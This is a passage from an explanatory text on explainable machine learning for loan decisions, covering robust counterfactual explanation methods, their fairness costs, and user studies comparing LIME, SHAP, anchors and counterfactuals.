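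*Robust* methods look for changes that should still produce the desired result after the model is updated. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that allow for randomness in retraining, shifts in the data, limited changes to the model's parameters, or people following the advice imperfectly. One method, RobX, makes copies of a proposed counterfactual with random noise added and runs the current model on them. It takes the average probability of the desired result across the copies and subtracts the standard deviation. If this score is too low, RobX moves the counterfactual towards a nearby training case whose score is high enough.

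Researchers had usually tested each method on the kind of model change it was designed for. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones on the same eight kinds of change, using neural networks and four data sets, with 1,000 changed models per data set. The table shows how often counterfactuals from three methods remained valid after the model changed, using breast cancer data.

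| Method | Small changes to parameters | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| APΔS (robust to small parameter changes) | 94% | 11% (new random start) |
| RBR (robust to shifts in the data) | 98% | 62% (resampled training data) |
| Wachter and colleagues' method (not robust) | 96% | 50% (new random start) |

APΔS has a probabilistic guarantee, but only for small changes to the parameters. Those changes altered an average of 0.95% of the models' predictions, whereas resampling the training data altered 4.9%. A firm that advertises "guaranteed" advice should therefore state which changes the guarantee covers.

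RobX did best, with at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals remaining valid under every kind of change on every data set. But the stricter of its two settings always required the largest changes to the input. On a home loan data set, that setting increased the average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 without making the advice more robust. APΔS always required the smallest changes to the input.

Robust methods also help when some of a person's details are missing. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026), when one value was missing, the median validity of the advice was 0.86 for robust methods and 0.71 for the others.

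The extra effort falls unevenly across groups. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that for sufficiently flexible models, a recommendation can become more robust only by moving towards cases where good outcomes dominate the training data. Those cases mostly reflect the majority's behaviour. Across data sets commonly used in fairness research, more robust recommendations usually went with a larger gap between groups in *social burden*, which combines how often the model rejects members of a group with how much they must change. Some methods kept recommending larger changes even after robustness had reached its maximum.

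Ganesh and colleagues want the bank to share the work. Retraining can produce many equally accurate models, so the bank could train several and deploy one that keeps its earlier promises. If a recommendation would survive in a share p of these models, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen models honours it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.5, the chance that at least one model honours an applicant's recommendation rises from 50% with one model to 87.5% with three. But this figure is for a single applicant, and the bank can deploy only one model for everyone. When the researchers chose the model that honoured the most recommendations, choosing from ten models helped and choosing from 100 helped more. The gains came mainly where about half of the recommendations would have survived anyway, and some applicants still lost out.

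Barocas and colleagues report a simpler proposal from Wachter and colleagues, that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. The bank would have to grant the loan to anyone who made the recommended changes, whatever its new model predicted. This protects applicants best, though a bank would presumably want a time limit and an exception for people whose circumstances had worsened in other ways.

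### Combining counterfactuals with contributions

An analyst can make SHAP more contrastive by changing its background data. *Counterfactual SHAP*, which Albini and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses counterfactuals as the background instead of a sample of all applicants. For the refused applicant, the background is the two nearest cases that get a loan, one without the missed payment and one with low debt. The base value is then 0.30, and the missed payment and the debt contribute 0.25 each. The short job contributes 0, because it is the same in all three cases.

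This list fits the applicant's question better than the usual one, which assigns 0.10 to the short job. But it still suggests that each change would lower the risk by 0.25, when either one alone would lower it by 0.50. The bank should show the counterfactuals as well as the list.

When there are more than two outcomes, an analyst can explain the difference between two of the model's scores. Because Shapley values are additive, a feature's contribution to the difference is its contribution to one score minus its contribution to the other. Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant for a cheap loan and for an expensive one. If a steady income adds 0.1 to both scores, it contributes nothing to the difference between them.

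Mothilal and colleagues proposed in 2021 using counterfactuals to check contribution lists. They measure how *necessary* a feature is by how often changing it alone changes the result, and how *sufficient* it is by how far holding it fixed prevents other changes from altering the result. They found that the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. In the loan model, the missed payment and the high debt are each necessary for the refusal, but neither is sufficient without the other. The short job is neither necessary nor sufficient, even though it contributes positively to the risk.

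## How people perform with lists, rules and contrasts

Researchers test whether explanations help people by showing them a model's predictions with different kinds of explanation, or with none, and measuring what they do next. Röber and colleagues cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing a method for counterfactuals include such a test.

### What the experiments measure

Some experiments ask people to predict the model's output for new cases. Others ask them to do the same task as the model with its help, such as estimating a price or deciding on a loan. Researchers also record how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong, how long they take, which explanation they prefer and how confident they feel.

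These measures often give different results. Suppose a model gets five out of eight loan decisions right. Someone who always copies it will also get five right, even without understanding it. Predicting its output perfectly shows a good understanding of the model, but spotting its three mistakes takes other knowledge. Relying on the model more helps in five cases and hurts in three, so greater reliance is not a benefit in itself.

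### Predicting the model

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME in an experiment with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The experiment used two models, one that predicted income and one that predicted reoffending. For one model, the students first looked at ten predictions without explanations and tried to predict the model's output for ten new cases. They predicted ten more cases after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. They then did the same with the other model and the other type of explanation.

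The students also predicted how a third model would answer questions about two photographs. No explanation had more than five terms. The researchers asked the students to predict only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision in the table covers only the cases where they made a prediction.

| Task and number of explanations seen | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Cases answered, LIME | Cases answered, anchors | Seconds per case, LIME | Seconds per case, anchors |
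|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Reoffending, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Reoffending, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| First photograph, one | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second photograph, one | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

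With anchors, students' precision was at least 93% in five of the six comparisons, and they always answered faster than with LIME. Precision with LIME ranged from 57.5% to 98.1%. On the first photograph, students using LIME did slightly worse than those with no explanation, who scored 61.5%. A rule is quick to apply because the reader only has to check whether its conditions hold. For a similar model, one anchor was the word "What", because the model answered "dog" to nearly any question about the picture that contained it.

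Students with anchors also chose "I don't know" much more often. That is sensible when a rule doesn't cover a case, but precision is measured only on the cases they answered. Multiplying precision by the share of cases answered gives a rough estimate of the share of all cases students got right, and LIME did better on this measure in all six comparisons. After one explanation of the income model, students with LIME got about 61% of all cases right and 28% wrong, while those with anchors got 43% right and none wrong. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, each method wins three of the six comparisons. Anchors are therefore the better choice when a wrong guess about the model does more harm than no guess.

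These percentages come from small samples. About 13 students saw each type of explanation for each task, and those with one anchor for the reoffending model answered only about 32 cases between them. LIME's precision for the same model fell from 98.1% to 72.9% after a second explanation, which is hard to explain except by chance or an unhelpful second example. The researchers had invented both methods, so they had no obvious reason to treat LIME unfairly, but they were presenting anchors as an improvement on it.

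A model is harder to predict when it makes mistakes. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested 46 people with experience of machine learning or data science. The model sorted Boston homes into three price classes using five features. In a trial run, people had relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers replaced the feature names with codes. Each participant saw explanations from either LIME or SHAP.

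After studying three homes with explanations, participants predicted the model's output for two others, both of which the model misclassified. They were right in 42% of cases with LIME and 34% with SHAP, counting "I don't know" as wrong, but the difference was not significant. Random guesses among the three price classes would be right 33% of the time. Many SHAP users gave the home's true price class instead of the model's mistaken one.

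The researchers then added explanations of counterfactual examples and of other homes that the model had misclassified. The share of correct predictions rose to 65% with LIME and 52% with SHAP. Practice could account for some or all of the improvement, because participants were answering the same questions about the same two homes for the second time. No control group repeated the questions without the new examples, so it is unclear how much combining lists with contrasts helped.

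In an earlier part of the experiment, participants answered questions about how particular features affected a prediction. SHAP users' scores were about a third lower for a home near the border between two classes than for one that the model classified confidently, while LIME users' scores hardly changed. Applicants are most likely to dispute close decisions, so a lender that uses SHAP should test its explanations on those cases.

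### Identifying the features that mattered

An online experiment with 280 people compared all three forms of explanation. It used two models, one that predicted the risk of reoffending from 8 features and one that predicted obesity from 15. Participants were split into 14 groups of 20. Twelve groups saw a LIME list, an anchor or a counterfactual, as either text or a chart, and two control groups saw no explanation. For each of four cases, participants selected the features they thought the model had used.

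The researchers measured what share of the selected features appeared in the explanation. For the obesity model, the median was 0.9 with rules, more than 0.5 with lists, and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, which was no better than with no explanation. Participants given rules also rated their own understanding highest, but only for the obesity model.

This measure is unfair to counterfactuals because they leave out many features that the model may use. Suppose a counterfactual names two features, and a participant selects those two plus three more that the model also used. The participant scores 0.4 even though all five answers are right. A low score may therefore mean that people correctly saw the counterfactual as incomplete.

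The researchers also measured the reverse, the share of the explanation's features that participants selected. People with an explanation did better on this measure than people without one. For the obesity model, text worked better than a chart for lists and rules, but a chart worked better for counterfactuals. If a study tests each type of explanation in only one format, researchers could easily mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the explanation.

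*Features of Explainability* (2022) cites an earlier study in which contrastive rules helped people identify the decisive feature and made them feel they understood the system better. Contrastive examples were less effective. A contrast may therefore be easier to use when it is stated as a general condition than when readers have to work it out from a second case.

### Making better estimates and decisions

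People usually consult a model to help them make their own decision. Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest that used ten features. Each person saw one of four versions: no explanation, SHAP contributions, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range for each feature. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000.

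For the first 20 houses, participants saw the features, the model's price and the explanation, then estimated the true price. The table shows how their errors differed from those of the group with no explanation, on a standardized scale where a negative number means smaller errors.

| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP contributions | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
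| Counterfactual with ranges | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only the ranges did significantly better than no explanation. In the abstract, Röber and colleagues claim the "superiority" of ranges over the other explanations, but that doesn't follow, because a significant result for one method and a non-significant result for another do not make the difference between them significant. Ranges beat single counterfactuals by only 0.041, a third of the amount by which single counterfactuals beat no explanation. Röber and colleagues also report finding no significant differences between the types of explanation.

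They also treat a smaller error as a sign that the person understood the model better. But the model's price was on the screen, and people could reduce their error by staying close to it. The next 20 houses are a better test of understanding, because participants estimated both the true price and the model's price before seeing the model's answer. No group did significantly better than any other on either estimate.

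For the last 30 houses, participants chose whether to submit the model's estimate or their own. People who had seen ranges chose the model's estimate significantly more often than those with no explanation, though not when the researchers hid three of the ten features. The ranges may simply have made people trust the model more. Greater trust would also explain the smaller errors in the first part, since the model's estimates tended to be more accurate than people's.

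Another user study also supports ranges. It directly compared the two kinds of counterfactual and found that ranges significantly improved people's understanding, as measured by both a test and their own ratings.

Cau and Spano (2025) ran the most relevant experiment for lending, in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They recruited 288 people online to accept or reject loan applications with 11 features. One group had no help. A second saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation: three similar past applications, a SHAP list, an anchor or three counterfactuals.

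Participants practised on eight applications, learning the right answer after each, and then decided eight more for a small bonus. Cau and Spano expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they set a strict significance threshold of 0.01, which neither SHAP (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) met. The main test therefore gives a bank no firm reason to choose one form of explanation over another.

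### Knowing when to overrule the model

An explanation is most valuable when it helps someone notice that the model is wrong. The model in the loan experiment was wrong about three of the eight applications, and Cau and Spano later analysed those three separately. They conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy overall and encouraged people to follow correct predictions.

Their coefficients suggest a different interpretation. If the analysis uses wrong predictions as its baseline, as the labels imply, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 when the model was wrong (a log-odds of 0.87) and made almost no difference when it was right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03). That would be the kind of help a loan officer needs. However, the finding rests on three applications and an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

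The model's stated confidence had a clearer effect. When it was high, the odds that people agreed with the model were about 3.4 times as high as when it was low. Yet the researchers had chosen the applications so that only two of the four high-confidence predictions were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. A bank that displays a confidence score should check that the score is reliable before considering the form of the explanation.

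Explanations can also change how people respond to that score. Cau and Spano describe an earlier stock-trading study by Cau and colleagues in which people were more likely to accept a confident but wrong prediction when its explanation used similar past examples than when it used a list or a rule.

The 280-person experiment recorded how often people switched to the model's answer when it differed from their own. For the obesity model, they tended to switch more often with counterfactuals, or with no explanation, than with lists or rules. That model was right 78% of the time, so switching would usually have been wise. But each person saw only four cases, too few to show whether they switched when the model was right.

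### Preference and confidence

In the anchors experiment, the students' preferences mostly matched their performance. Of the 26, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but did better with anchors. Many students said applying a rule was easier than combining LIME's weights.

In other experiments, people were poor judges of their own understanding. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 of their participants which of the first two homes had been harder. Fifteen chose the first, and one said the charts had made sense by the second. None of the 15 answered the questions about the second home correctly. In the 280-person experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with how well they identified the features. Some people in the control groups did not seem to notice that they had received no explanation.

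Giving people more control does not necessarily help. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues ran a laboratory study with 64 non-experts, who could all generate new sets of counterfactuals as often as they liked. The settings were fixed for one group and changed at random for another, while a third group could choose which features to exclude and how much weight to give the others.

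The three groups did equally well on an objective test of how well they understood the model. People with fixed settings thought they understood it best, while those who controlled the settings reported the most mental effort and frustration. The result is a reason to avoid filling a lender's website with sliders, but it doesn't count against letting applicants explore, since every group could do that. Kölmel and colleagues also cite a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues (2023), in which people who explored several counterfactuals understood more than those who saw only one.

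In the loan experiment, participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP lists, although their decisions were no less accurate. The display may have caused some of this difficulty, because SHAP users saw one bar chart, while counterfactual users had to compare the original application with three others in which the changed values were highlighted. A sentence such as "With low debt, you would have got the loan" might have been easier to understand.

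The kind of explanation people want also depends on the situation. Trapp and colleagues showed 17 people explanations of a smart home's behaviour. The participants preferred a simple statement of the cause when they were short of time, and a counterfactual when they wanted to fix a problem. A refused loan applicant usually has a problem to fix, and a loan officer with a queue of applications may be short of time.

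### Reading too much into an explanation

A clear explanation can lead people to conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 people online in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They used four types of explanation: the structure of the model, a map of its decisions, a counterfactual and a measure of feature importance. For each one, participants judged a statement that the explanation supported and another that it gave no information about, and rated their confidence in each answer.

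The models were logistic regressions and decision trees, which are simple enough to explain exactly. Any false conclusion therefore came from the reader, not from a poor approximation of the model.

People understood feature importance and the decision map best, but they also drew unsupported conclusions from these explanations most often. Counterfactuals and the model's structure were harder to understand but misled fewer people. Those who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who recognized that the explanation did not settle the question. A lender that tests its letters only by asking whether customers find them clear could therefore choose the most misleading version.

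Xuan and colleagues give the example of a reader who takes a counterfactual as a guide to which features matter most. If the bank tells the refused applicant only that low debt would have got the loan, the applicant may conclude that debt counted for more than the missed payment, when the two counted equally.

People also misjudge how widely an explanation applies. In this experiment, participants used explanations of the whole model to draw conclusions about individual cases. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people made the opposite mistake with contribution lists, treating the explanation of one prediction as a description of the whole model.

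Poor charts add to the problem. SHAP's charts in Jalali and colleagues' experiment used a different scale for each case, so the longest bar looked long even when every contribution was small, and some participants took it for a large effect. LIME users were confused when the list gave different ranges for the same feature in two homes of the same class. A fixed scale would solve the first problem. The second comes from how LIME divides values into bins, so the reader needs a note explaining the bins.

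One remedy is to add a second explanation that corrects the most likely misreading of the first. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes choosing pairs of explanations that complement each other without repeating the same information. The refused applicant's contribution list, for example, could come with the sentence "Clearing either the missed payment or the debt would have been enough." But more material can confuse people. In Jalali and colleagues' experiment, six of the 22 SHAP users said that the extra examples of misclassified homes hadn't helped at all and had left them more confused.

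### Who took part, and in what conditions

Most participants in these experiments were students, data scientists or people recruited online. They had no loan at stake, and none of the experiments tested whether an explanation helped a refused applicant succeed next time, which is the main purpose of a counterfactual. Poor results at estimating prices or listing the model's features are therefore only weak evidence against giving counterfactuals to applicants.

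Participants may also have read the explanations less carefully than an applicant would. Röber and colleagues paid them £1.50, plus a chance to win a £50 gift card, for a session of about 25 minutes. They answered a survey and considered 70 houses, which left about 20 seconds per house. The researchers acknowledge that some answers may have been superficial. Explanations that didn't help these participants might still help an applicant who spends much longer reading a refusal letter.

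The explanations were also short. LIME's lists had at most five terms in the anchors experiment, and Jalali and colleagues' model had five features. The lists in the 280-person experiment combined the small contributions into a single entry. We can't tell from these results how people would cope with 300 SHAP values, or with an anchor of nine conditions for a borderline case.

Expertise also affects the results, though not always in the expected direction. In Jalali and colleagues' study, participants with more data science experience did better than the less experienced with SHAP but worse with LIME, apparently because the less experienced took more time. Cau and Spano cite a study by Wang and Yin (2022) on predicting reoffending, in which contribution lists worked well for people who knew something about the subject.

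In the loan experiment, by contrast, participants rated their experience of approving loans at 1.83 out of 5 on average, so professional loan officers might use the same explanations quite differently. A bank could find out by giving its own staff past applications with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong, and comparing their decisions with and without each form of explanation. Cau and Spano also compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with those who don't, and found no significant difference in accuracy.
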